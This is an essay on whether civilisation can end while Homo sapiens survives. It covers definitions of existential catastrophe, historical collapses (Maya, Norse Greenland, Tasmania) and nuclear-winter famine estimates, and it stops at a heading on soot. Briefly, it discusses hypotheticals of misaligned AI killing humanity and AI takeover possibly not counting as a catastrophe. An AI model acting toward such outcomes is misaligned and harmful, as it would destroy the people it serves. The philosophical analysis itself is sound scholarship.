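# Can a civilisation end while its species survives, and which risks end both?

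## The difference between losing a civilisation and losing a species

Civilisational collapse and human extinction are different. A civilisation is a large society's working body of knowledge, institutions and technology, together with the agents who keep it going. Homo sapiens is a biological species that lived without civilisation for most of its history, so people can live without one. It is harder to say whether a civilisation could continue without people, because so far its agents have always been human.

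Writers have described the fall of cities and empires since antiquity, but the idea that humanity could die out is much more recent. The philosopher Émile Torres writes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) that almost nobody in the West before the nineteenth century believed human extinction was possible. Most people accepted the "Great Chain of Being", a picture of nature as complete and perfect, from which no link could go missing, and most also believed that God had other plans for humanity. The naturalist Georges Cuvier and others discredited this picture of nature in the early 1800s. Philosophers have explored a range of views on the ethics of extinction only since about 2015, and they still use "human extinction" to mean several different events.

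### Two endings and four outcomes

*Civilisational collapse* is the failure of the government, food, water and power systems that a civilisation depends on. A collapse is global when nearly all of these systems fail at once across the world. Some collapses are temporary. In an *unrecovered collapse*, people survive but never regain an advanced technological civilisation. *Species extinction* is the death of the last member of a species, which here means Homo sapiens unless another species is named.

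A civilisation can end or survive, and so can the species, which gives four outcomes:

- Both survive. The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people and ended neither.
- Only the species survives. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, after which advanced technological civilisation never returns.
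- Only the civilisation survives. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, describes computer scientists who create a population of intelligent machines, after which Homo sapiens dwindles until nobody is left. If the machines keep human knowledge and industry in use, the civilisation has outlived its builders.
- Neither survives. A pathogen kills every human being, and there is nobody else to keep the power stations running.

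A civilisation can outlast the species that built it only if it has a *successor*, meaning any agents that carry it on, whether descendants, another species or machines.

### Coupling as two probabilities

*Coupling* is how probable it is that the end of the civilisation brings the end of the species, or the reverse. It takes two numbers, because the dependence can be strong in one direction and weak in the other:

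P(species ends | civilisation ends)

P(civilisation ends | species ends)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose someone could list 10,000 equally likely futures for the next thousand years and sort them by what survives (the figures are invented).

| | Species survives | Species ends |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation survives | 8,999 | 1 |
| Civilisation ends | 981 | 19 |

Civilisation ends in 1,000 of these futures, and the species also ends in 19 of them, so P(species ends | civilisation ends) is 1.9 per cent. The species ends in 20 futures, and civilisation also ends in 19 of them, so P(civilisation ends | species ends) is 95 per cent. Figures like these would fit a world where survivors can live by farming and foraging but only humans can run the machinery. If instead civilisation alone ended in 1 future and the species alone ended in 981, the two probabilities would change places.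 Those figures would fit a world where machines run everything and the last humans live in sealed habitats, breathing air that the machines supply.

The two numbers constrain each other. Their ratio always equals the ratio of the overall chances:

P(species ends | civilisation ends) / P(civilisation ends | species ends) = P(species ends) / P(civilisation ends)

The probability that civilisation and the species both end cannot exceed the probability that the species ends. The chance that the species ends if civilisation does is therefore at most the probability of the species ending divided by the probability of civilisation ending. For example, someone who thinks civilisation is fifty times as likely to end as the species must accept that this chance is at most one in fifty.

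Both figures need a time limit, because over a long enough period both probabilities reach 1. As Greaves points out, humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe. The figures also show only how often the two endings occur together, not why. A collapse might kill the survivors by cutting off their food, or a *common cause*, a single factor that strikes all groups of survivors together, might mean that their chances are not independent. For example, if 100 groups each have a 90 per cent chance of dying out and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 3 in 100,000, but it rises to 90 per cent if one hazard decides the fate of every group at once.

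A single figure for P(species ends | civilisation ends) obscures the differences between causes. It averages over wars, diseases and political failures, some of which endanger isolated farmers and islanders far more than others do.

### What has to pass on

A civilisation continues only if its knowledge, and a working technical base on which to apply it, pass to agents who use both. A library that nobody can read is not enough. Neither is a skilled population with no tools, fuel or metal, unless it can produce them from what it knows.

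In a *continuation*, a successor inherits the earlier civilisation's knowledge, institutions or technology and keeps using them. In a *replacement*, a new civilisation arises after the old one has ended and inherits little or nothing from it. If an intelligent species evolved millions of years after humans and found no trace of them except odd layers in the rock, its civilisation would be a replacement. Many cases fall between the two. *The Drake Equation at 60* (John Gertz, 2021) observes that after the Babylonian Empire fell, people went on keeping cattle, throwing pots and shooting arrows. The empire's institutions were gone, but much of its technical base survived. Whether that counts as the end of a civilisation depends on whether the term means the Babylonian state or the wider body of techniques that Babylon shared with its neighbours.

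A species can also survive without continuity between its generations. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which humans live as separate generations, each unaware that an earlier one existed. The species survives without a break, but each generation starts from scratch and so replaces the last rather than continuing it. Frick concludes that much of what people mean by "humanity" would be missing.

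Gertz supplies the opposite case, in which the species goes and the technique stays. *Homo erectus* no longer walks the Earth, but it presumably evolved into Homo sapiens, and its toolmaking passed along the line and improved. He uses the example to criticise the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake jotted down in 1961 as an agenda for a conference on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence:

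N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of civilisations in the Milky Way now sending signals to Earth. The first six factors are the rate at which Sun-like stars form, the fraction with planets, the number of Earth-like planets around each, and the fractions of those planets with life, with intelligence capable of signalling, and with attempts at contact. L is how long the signalling lasts or, on a broader reading, the average lifetime of a civilisation.

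Drake thought that the other factors roughly cancel out, leaving N = L, so the number of civilisations equals their lifetime in years. A lifetime of 100 years, which theorists could easily imagine during the Cold War, gives 100 civilisations. A lifetime of a million years, the rough span that Gertz gives for species of large mammals, gives a million. Gertz objects that both figures may measure the wrong thing, because useful technologies nearly always outlast the civilisation that made them, and a species may evolve into another that keeps its skills. L therefore need not be the lifetime of one species or one civilisation. Astronomers need to know how long technology stays detectable, even if it passes from one civilisation or species to another.

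He extends the point to a network of self-repairing probes that still exchange a library of knowledge after every civilisation that contributed to it has died out. Such a network would have the knowledge and the technical base. Whether it would be a continuation depends on whether the probes are agents that use that knowledge or only a well-maintained archive.

The *Homo erectus* example is weaker than it looks as evidence about losing a species today. The change took place within one line of descent, without a gap between the old toolmakers and the new ones. Making a stone tool also takes little more than a suitable stone and having watched someone do it. The example supports the claim that a technique can pass from one species to another under nearly the easiest conditions possible. It doesn't support the claim that a technique can survive a gap of centuries, or that one species can hand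 on an industrial system that depends on millions of specialists.

If Gertz is right, *Homo erectus* underwent pseudoextinction, in which a species disappears because its descendants have changed enough to count as another. The usual example is the non-avian dinosaurs, since birds descend from some of them. Where the old species ends is partly a choice about naming. *Homo sapiens* could also end this way, without any catastrophe. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), gives the example of a descendant species that is wiser, fitter and more altruistic than present humans, and presents it as a difficulty for anyone who equates existential risk with human extinction. Finneron-Burns suggests that a species which evolved from ours would probably have greater abilities. That seems too hopeful, because natural selection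 favours whatever reproduces. She herself cites a scenario in which humans evolve to be very numerous and unintelligent, in which case the lineage would survive but the civilisation would not.

### How the existential-risk literature draws the line

Work on existential risk mostly sets species membership aside. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to establish the field, defines an existential risk as one that could either wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" before its time or do severe and lasting damage to its chances of developing well. If either happens, it is an *existential catastrophe*. Bostrom worded the definition this way, in a passage Finneron-Burns quotes, because the biological concept of a species need not track "what we have reason to value".

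Taken literally, the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" in Bostrom's definition covers even a species that evolved long after humans and inherited nothing from them. But Bostrom wrote in 2009 that the fate of such a substitute species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Anyone who uses the definition therefore has to decide whether they care about the continuation of humanity or also about a species that replaces it.

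Greaves reaches a similar definition in steps. She begins with the simplest version, that an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species. But humanity must die out some day, so extinction as such cannot be the catastrophe, and she adds the word "premature".

Next she replaces "the human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth". She thinks human extinction would be especially bad because humans have two special properties: an unusually high capacity for well-being, and an intelligence that has produced technology, large populations and some prospect of settling other worlds. Homo sapiens might evolve into something else, or give way to engineered posthumans, artificial intelligence or a rival species that arose through mutation. None of these need be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as the successors have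 those two properties.

She also drops the words "on Earth", because nothing of intrinsic moral importance would be lost if the planet became uninhabitable while humans or relevantly similar successors lived equally well elsewhere. An unrelated alien civilisation in a distant galaxy, however, would not make up for the end of life from Earth. She therefore defines an existential catastrophe as the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life."

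She then loosens her definition in a footnote, where she writes that the more basic aim is for large numbers of beings with good lives to exist through the long future. If non-sentient AI took over and humans died out, but the AI went on to create great numbers of other beings whose lives went well, that need not be an existential catastrophe. It seems to meet her definition of one, though, because for a time no sentient, intelligent life from Earth would remain. The footnote suggests that her argument depends on welfare, and that the new rulers' sentience was only a proxy for it.

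Greaves has a different reason for moving on from the extinction definition. It leaves out cases that seem about as bad, even though Homo sapiens survives in them. She lists the permanent fall to subsistence already described, a totalitarian regime that controls the world forever, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can feed. To include these cases, she considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, where that value means whatever would be lost if humanity went painlessly extinct at once.

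Under this wider definition, nobody can be certain at the time whether an event qualifies. Greaves makes this point about a dictatorship that looks permanent but might still fall, and it applies equally to collapse. Fifty years after the last power station stopped, the survivors could not know whether civilisation would eventually recover. She then discusses definitions based on *expected* value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probability, which an observer can at least estimate before the outcome is known.

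### Kinds of extinction and meanings of "humanity"

Torres distinguishes at least six types of extinction that humanity could undergo, three of which matter for the boundary between species and civilisation. *Terminal extinction* happens if Homo sapiens dies out for ever. *Final extinction* happens if Homo sapiens dies out and leaves no successors. *Normative extinction* happens if there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

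Misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, shows that one type of extinction can happen without another. Torres argues that if such a system killed everyone and went on existing, the result would be terminal extinction without final extinction, because the AI would itself be a successor. If it then did nothing except manufacture paperclips, most people would say that normative extinction had happened too. Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, but the paperclip-making AI would continue our civilisation only if it kept and used some of our knowledge and technology.

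Torres built these distinctions for a polemical purpose. Torres argues that transhumanists, who want to improve on human nature through technology, and longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, fear final and normative extinction but do not ultimately care about terminal extinction. That fits some writers well, such as Derek Shiller, who argued in 2017 for engineering human extinction so that resources could go to artificial beings with better lives. It fits Toby Ord and Greaves less well. Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is a standard work on existential risk, asks only that "humanity" include any new moral agents that humans give rise to, which does not commit anyone to giving up humans. Greaves claims only that replacement *need* not be a catastrophe from an impartial standpoint, and she mentions separately that a person might have special concern for humans.

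Finneron-Burns, a philosopher at the University of Western Ontario, examines the meaning of "humanity", whereas Torres distinguishes different meanings of "extinction". She starts with the dictionary meaning, all living human beings collectively, and tests it against three imagined futures. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In The Stupid Virus, an infection removes people's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science. In Hell on Earth, every human lives a wretched life, perhaps under a worldwide tyranny. Homo sapiens still exists in all three, but she expects most readers to feel that humanity has ended.

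One could respond by defining humanity through what humans do: reason, culture, discovery and flourishing. But then humanity could continue without humans, for instance as minds copied from brains into computers, or as conscious machines. Bostrom and Ord accept something close to this. Finneron-Burns does not, and her definition requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. On her account, humanity ends in all three of her cases, and also if machines replace humans, however much the machines achieve.

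Her definition captures what many people seem to care about, but it makes "extinction" awkward to use. In Hell on Earth, humanity would be extinct while billions of people were alive and suffering, and we would need another word for the death of the last person. The biological sense works better for measuring coupling because it separates whether people survive from how well they live. Even in that sense, the point at which a species is lost can be unclear. The couple in Last Man Standing are alive, but their species will very probably die out. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) gives estimates ranging from 150 to 40,000 people for the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to persist.

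### Which disputes are about words, and which about value

Here are five futures, sorted by the three main vocabularies.

| What happens | Torres's type | Catastrophe on Greaves's extinction definition? | Has humanity ended, for Finneron-Burns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive at subsistence level for good | None of the three | No | Only if reason, culture or flourishing has gone |
| Engineered descendants replace Homo sapiens | Terminal | No, if intelligent and sentient | Yes, unless their bodies still count as human |
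| Sentient, intelligent machines replace humans | Terminal | No | Yes |
| Non-sentient machines replace humans | Terminal, and normative for those who prize consciousness | Yes by its letter, subject to the footnote | Yes |
| Everyone dies early and nobody follows | Final | Yes | Yes |

Much of the disagreement between the columns is about what the word "extinction" means. Nobody disputes what happens in any row, and a speaker can avoid the word by saying "Homo sapiens died out and machines carried on." Confusion arises when people use the word without explaining it. EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the term in its entry *Human extinction* as the destruction of all members of Homo sapiens, but many of the same readers also encounter Bostrom's broader use of "humanity". Torres points out that two people can both say they oppose human extinction when one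 wants to preserve our species and the other would welcome its replacement.

Better definitions would expose that second disagreement but not resolve it. They also would not settle whether extinction is bad for any reason beyond the suffering and early deaths. Torres separates Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. What Torres calls equivalence views place all the badness in the process, while further-loss views hold that the state is also bad because of what will now never exist. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Torres holds an equivalence view and thinks the loss of the last 1 per cent differs from the loss of the rest only in degree.

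The two camps rank the four outcomes very differently. Parfit thinks that whether a few people survive matters more than nearly everything else about the disaster, while an equivalence theorist thinks it matters as much as those few lives do. They disagree even when nobody suffers. If everyone freely chose to have no children, an equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in the result, whereas the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Some people hold *pro-extinctionist* views, on which it would be better for humanity not to exist, though most of them would still condemn a violent ending.

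One view is that the loss of Homo sapiens matters in itself, even if able and happy successors replace us. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* describes a recent group of theorists who hold that the reasons to prevent extinction come partly from the value of humanity's own existence, as well as from the welfare of future lives. Frick, for example, argues that humanity has "final value", meaning value for its own sake. But he cites capacities such as language, moral reasoning, art and a sense of history, and a successor might have all of these. His argument gives a reason to keep such capacities in the world, but it is much less clear that it gives a reason for humans to be the ones who have them.

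Finneron-Burns recognises that anyone who wants the stronger conclusion has to explain why human bodies matter, and she turns to Bernard Williams for an answer. From the point of view of the cosmos, it makes no difference whether humans or robots write music. It may still matter to humans that humans write it, because they feel kinship with their own kind. This seems to me the best reason for valuing the species as such, and it doesn't depend on human tissue having some mysterious property. It also explains why the argument so often stalls, since one side is discussing what is good from no particular point of view and the other what is good from a human one. Its weakness is that people may feel the same kinship with beings outside their species. Parents whose grandchildren carried heavily edited genomes would probably still think of them as family, even if taxonomists classed them as a different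 species.

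## Past societies that collapsed while their people lived on

Historical collapses are evidence about only one of the two coupling figures, the chance that the species ends if civilisation does. States and cities have fallen many times, and Homo sapiens has survived. How reassuring this is depends on what kept people alive each time, which differed a good deal between the Maya lowlands, Norse Greenland and Tasmania.

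### The Classic Maya lowlands

In the eighth century CE the Maya lived in dozens of rival city-states across the forests of what are now southern Mexico, Guatemala, Belize and western Honduras. Between about 750 and 1050, people abandoned nearly all the lowland cities or stayed on in much smaller numbers. Demarest (2013), in *The Collapse of the Classic Maya Kingdoms of the Southwestern Petén*, argues that a political system ended while the wider Maya tradition continued elsewhere. Each state centred on a *k'uhul ajaw*, or "holy lord", who held religious, military and political power and kept the loyalty of nobles and commoners through spectacular ceremonies. Temples, palaces and carved inscriptions served those ceremonies, and the building and carving stopped when the lords fell. The last dated monuments went up no later than 998 CE, according to *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal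 droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*.

The end came earliest and most violently in the south-western Petén, in northern Guatemala. Villagers began to leave between 700 and 730, attackers destroyed major centres, and by 800 many city-states had shrunk to a few clusters of huts or to nothing. Demarest traces this to the courts' own success. Polygamy and patronage enlarged the noble class, every new court wanted jade, quetzal feathers and a palace, and the courts fought over the river route that carried these goods. War and building then took labour from farming.

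Drought is the best-known rival explanation, and there is strong evidence of severe droughts in parts of the lowlands. But the cause may have differed from place to place. Gwinneth, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for highly variable land use but a stable climate*, reconstructed 3,300 years of rainfall and land use in the south-west and found no strong sign of local drought. They attribute the decline there to social, political or wider regional factors, which fits Demarest's account of the same area. Some cities in the drier north also grew while the south emptied.

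The highest current estimates of the Maya population come from lidar, an aerial laser survey that reveals buildings under the forest. Francisco Estrada-Belli and colleagues put the population between 600 and 900 CE at 9.5 to 16 million, according to Tulane University's *Ancient Maya population may have topped 16 million, Tulane research shows*. That is 100 to 168 people per square kilometre across the 95,000 square kilometres they studied. These estimates depend on how many houses were occupied at the same time, and some archaeologists favour far lower densities.

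Nobody knows how many people died and how many moved away. The genomes of seven people buried at Copán, a city in Honduras, show that the population shrank sharply about 1,200 years ago. Shigeki Nakagome, one of the geneticists, says in Live Science's *Genomes from ancient Maya people reveal collapse of population and civilization* that the population did not die out entirely. *Decoding the Past*, a thesis on the same genomes, finds genetic continuity in the Maya region from before the first cities to the present. Seven genomes from one city cannot give a death toll for the lowlands, but they do show that the Maya survived.

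After the Maya collapse, political power moved north and towards the coasts. *Ancient Lowland Maya neighborhoods* describes the cities of the next five centuries as having large populations and more collective forms of government. The last Maya city held out against the Spanish until 1697, according to Discover's *The Disastrous Maya Collapse Knocked Down an Entire Network of Cities*. Several million people speak Mayan languages today, and many of them still grow maize.

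Maya farming helps to explain why so much survived. In most areas, Demarest writes, local communities probably decided what to plant and where, and each district fed itself. Long-distance trade was mainly in luxuries for rituals and the courts. Farmers could therefore keep their seed and their knowledge of the soil when their king fell. The largest cities, such as Tikal and Calakmul, depended more on regional economies. Although the Maya survived as a people, the area around these cities, the heartland of their Classic civilisation, never filled up again. It was still thinly settled when the Spanish arrived, and much of it is forest today.

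### Norse Greenland

Norse society in Greenland disappeared along with its local population. *Why Did the Viking Disappear from Greenland* recounts from the Icelandic sagas that Erik the Red landed there in about 985 with a large fleet. His followers founded an Eastern and a Western Settlement in the sheltered fjords, where they kept livestock, hunted seals and walrus, built stone churches and traded with Europe. Discover's *The Greenland Viking Mystery* gives an older estimate of 5,000 to 6,000 people at the peak, but more recent estimates are closer to 2,000 or 3,000. The Western Settlement ended in the mid-1300s and the Eastern Settlement about a century later.

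The last written news from Norse Greenland is of two Icelanders marrying at Hvalsey Church in 1408. The visitors reached home in 1410, and World History Encyclopedia's *The Disappearance of Norse Greenland* notes that their account contains no hint of decline. In 1721 Denmark–Norway sent missionaries to restore Christianity among the settlers' descendants. According to *Norse settlements in Greenland*, the missionaries found no Norse and baptised the Inuit instead.

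The Inuit had become the larger population by about 1300, and their boats and hunting equipment suited the coast better than cattle did. Their survival shows that Greenland was still habitable, though a cooling climate and fewer ships from Europe had made it a hard place to live as a Norse farmer.

Scholars disagree about whether the last Norse in Greenland died there or left. Some propose that they died from starvation, pirate raids or fighting with the Inuit. Others argue that they emigrated, which could have happened gradually. A settlement of 2,000 people is never far from the smallest size that can sustain itself, so if a few young adults left each year, births would fall and the remaining farms would run short of workers. Archaeologists have also found few valuables in the ruins, as one would expect if the owners took them when they left. No surviving record in Iceland or Norway describes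 a large group of arrivals, but small numbers arriving over several decades might have gone unrecorded. Both explanations could be true, since hunger is a good reason to leave, and the Western Settlement may have ended differently from the Eastern one.

Whether most of the Greenland Norse starved or left affects how closely their case links the end of a society to the deaths of its people. If most starved, the failure of their economy killed them. If most left, they survived because Iceland and Norway were still there to take them in, whereas survivors of a worldwide collapse would have nowhere comparable to go.

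### Tasmania and the loss of skills

A population might also slowly lose its skills, as may have happened in Tasmania. The islanders were hunter-gatherers without states, so theirs was not a civilisational collapse, but the case is relevant because survivors of such a collapse might also be few and isolated from everyone else.

People had reached Tasmania by about 41,000 years ago, when land still joined it to Australia, according to *First People Arrived in Tasmania 41,000 Years Ago* (Archaeology). *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) dates the flooding of that land to between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, while *The archaeology of eastern Lutruwita (Tasmania)* (Cosgrove, Webb and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 14,000. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, perhaps 4,000 people lived on the island, with a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200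 kilometres away had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes.

Henrich argues that isolation caused the difference. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers about 4,000 years old. By about 3,500 years ago bone tools had disappeared. Fish bones also disappear by 3,800 years ago, though the earlier bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians perhaps never fished.

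Some archaeologists think that such equipment was not worth making in a cold maritime climate. Henrich counters that the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego lived in an environment at least as harsh and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. Their population was at least twice that of the Tasmanians, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

In his model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better through luck or experiment. In a large group somebody will probably beat the old expert, and the next generation copies that person. In a small group perhaps nobody does, and the standard slips. The average change in skill per generation is

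Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Here α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β how widely copies vary, and N how many people learn from one another. The term ln N is the natural logarithm of N, and ε is a constant, about 0.577. Copying errors pull skill down through α, but variation between learners pushes it up, because some of their mistakes turn out to be improvements. Skill grows only if N exceeds a threshold:

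N\* = e^(α/β − ε)

The threshold rises steeply as a skill becomes harder to copy. The table shows two hypothetical skills as the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, a drop Henrich also uses as an illustration.

| | α/β | Learners needed | Change per generation, N = 4,000 | Change per generation, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder skill | 8 | about 1,700 | +0.87β | −0.52β |
| Easier skill | 5 | about 80 | +3.87β | +2.48β |

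In Henrich's model, when the number of learners drops, the harder skill decays while the easier one keeps improving, but more slowly. Henrich sees the same pattern in Tasmania, where stone tools became finer during the same millennia that bone tools disappeared. The decline stops once the remaining techniques are easy enough for the number of learners, so the model predicts a simpler way of life rather than extinction.

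Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the history. They argue that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that in simulations where people copy only their parents, population size has no consistent effect on skill. A group that loses its best net-makers could also practise more, or accept a smaller catch. Bone points are the only artefacts that the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The islanders went on making baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make than bone points.

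In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that the 2004 paper already accounted for learning from parents. If people copy the expert a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. This slows change but leaves the threshold the same unless p is zero. They also cite evidence that young foragers do learn from hunters who are better than their parents. This version of the equation assumes that copying a parent loses no skill on average. If it does lose some, a group needs even more learners to maintain its skill level.

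The reply leaves the more damaging objection, which comes from Tasmanian archaeology, to a separate paper. If the islanders gave up an easy tool and kept harder ones, they did the opposite of what the model predicts.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that test population size alongside another possible cause, such as environmental risk, and only two find the predicted link with complexity. Henrich and colleagues object that many of the negative studies used census figures, when the relevant number is how many people share information, including people in neighbouring groups. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups preserved more complex skills. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* found the reverse with paper planes. Flight distances improved when each participant saw one earlier plane, but not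 when they saw two or four, perhaps because the extra examples overloaded their memories. Small, isolated groups can plausibly lose difficult skills, but Tasmania is a disputed example.

Aboriginal Tasmanians survived at least ten thousand years of isolation, whatever they lost during it. British colonisation in the nineteenth century killed most of the population through violence, disease and forced removal. Their descendants live in Tasmania today.

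### How long states last and how populations recover

Three cases can illustrate how societies collapse, but they are too few to show how often it happens. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer, Luke Kemp and colleagues analysed the lifespans of 324 premodern states with the methods that actuaries use for human deaths. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest that growing inequality, environmental damage or rising complexity might make states more fragile as they age. But the end of a state is a much milder event than the collapse of a civilisation, since a conqueror or a new dynasty can end a state without disrupting the harvest.

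In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024), Philip Riris and colleagues studied populations rather than governments, using radiocarbon dates as a rough measure of population in 16 regions over 30,000 years. They identified 154 downturns. Populations that had suffered frequent downturns resisted later ones better and recovered from them faster. Farmers and herders had more downturns than other groups but were also better at recovering. This general tendency to recover does not hold everywhere, and the central Maya lowlands were still thinly settled a thousand years after their collapse.

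In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp goes further and argues that early states were largely systems by which a few people controlled the food and labour of everyone else, so their collapse sometimes left ordinary people better off. Skeletons show, for instance, that people grew taller and healthier after the western Roman Empire fell. The Maya case partly fits, since the courts Demarest describes demanded ever more labour from farmers, and the later cities shared power more widely. But average height after a collapse leaves out the people who died from war and hunger, and survivors may eat well partly because there are fewer people to feed.

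Kemp thinks a modern collapse would harm people more than past ones did, because states now have nuclear weapons, the whole world shares one economy, and most people could not go back to farming if that economy failed.

### Why the record may be too reassuring

Humanity's survival of past state collapses can't be used to calculate the risk of extinction from a global collapse, because nearly all of those collapses could not have ended the species. A collapse in Guatemala, for example, could not have killed people in China. If 324 states had collapsed without an extinction, we could be 95 per cent confident that the chance of extinction per collapse was below about 1 per cent, but only if that chance was the same and independent for each collapse.

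The historical record also has a bias that more excavation cannot remove. If any past collapse had killed everyone, nobody would be here to study it, so historians would find no human extinctions in the record however high the risk had been. Local disappearances are more informative because outsiders survive to notice them. Norse Greenland therefore deserves more weight as evidence than its population of a few thousand would suggest.

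Neighbours helped in the other cases too. The northern Maya kept farming, building and writing while the southern cities emptied. After a worldwide collapse, no intact society would remain to preserve what others had lost, and survivors would depend on contact with one another. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* offers some encouragement. In its simulations, scattered groups kept complex practices through hard times as long as they adopted them from distant camps at least as fast as they lost them. But hunter-gatherer practices are a modest test, and it is much harder to say whether survivors could rebuild industry.

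Past societies also differed from ours in how people got their food. Most people grew their own and could keep doing so after their state collapsed. Today more than half of humanity lives in towns and cities, and many farmers rely on bought seed, fuel and fertiliser. A collapse that might hardly have changed what a Maya farmer ate would leave a modern city hungry within weeks.

More than a billion people still farm for subsistence, several times the population of the world when the Maya cities emptied. Even if everyone in the cities starved, these farmers would outnumber any population that survived an ancient collapse, and they live on several continents under many different governments. Some of them buy part of their food, and many would miss modern medicines and tools, but farmers managed without these for most of history.

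This reply is strong when trade, finance or government fails, because the people who depend least on these systems are harmed least. It is much weaker when something ruins harvests everywhere, such as the loss of sunlight after a nuclear war. A family that lives on its own crop has little else to eat when that crop fails, and if its neighbours' crops have failed too, nobody nearby can help.

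## Nuclear winter and the survivors it would leave

Nuclear winter is the darkness and cold that might follow a war in which nuclear weapons set many cities on fire. It is the best-studied way that harvests could fail almost everywhere at once. Hunger could kill far more people than the explosions, many of them in countries that no bomb had hit. A famine on that scale could end global civilisation. It is much less likely to end the species, because the cold would be milder in some places and a few thousand survivors might be enough.

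### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion gives off a pulse of heat that can ignite materials kilometres away, followed by a blast wave that wrecks buildings and starts more fires. If there is enough fuel, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single column of hot rising air that sucks in wind from all sides. The smoke contains black carbon, or soot, whose effect on the climate depends on how high it rises. According to the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), rain and contact with the ground remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has no rain and very little vertical mixing, so soot can stay there for years.

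Soot also absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which then rises and carries the soot higher. Smoke from the large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere this way. Those fires confirm that the process happens, but they sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, while the smallest war that modellers usually study would send up 5 million tonnes.

The ground below the soot receives less sunlight, so land cools quickly, the oceans cool more slowly, and rainfall changes within about two weeks. Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each detonate 50 weapons roughly the size of the Hiroshima bomb. In their model, 5 million tonnes of soot caused the lowest average surface temperatures in a thousand years. The hot soot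 also destroyed 20 to 50 per cent of the ozone over populated areas, which would expose people and crops to much more ultraviolet light.

In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers extended the calculation to famine. They studied six war scenarios, four of which appear here.

| War | Warheads | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
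| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies against Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The team used a climate model to estimate temperature, rainfall and sunlight for each part of the world. They fed these estimates into a crop model that simulated maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and assumed that all other crops would do as badly as these four on average. They used a separate model for sea fish. In the largest war they modelled, cropland cooled by nearly 15 °C at the worst point, and three to four years after the war the crops yielded about 90 per cent fewer calories than normal.

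To estimate how many people would starve, the team assumed that countries stopped trading food, ate their stores in the first year and gave people half of the grain that now feeds livestock. They then calculated how many people each country could keep alive on 1,911 kilocalories a day if everyone else received nothing. The totals of more than 2 billion and more than 5 billion dead are therefore the people the remaining food could not support, out of a world population of 6.7 billion in 2010.

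Trade matters a great deal in the smaller wars. The team found that even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if countries shared it equally, wasted none and gave people all the crops now grown for animals. Nobody expects that after a nuclear war, but it means that most of the 2.5 billion deaths would result as much from the failure of trade and government as from the cold. In the largest war, even perfect sharing would leave billions without enough to eat.

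The estimates also leave out ways farmers might adapt, such as planting hardier crops, building greenhouses or growing seaweed. But they leave out further harms too, namely shortages of fuel and fertiliser, damage from ultraviolet light, and radioactive contamination, and nobody knows which set of omissions would have the larger effect.

### The dispute over soot

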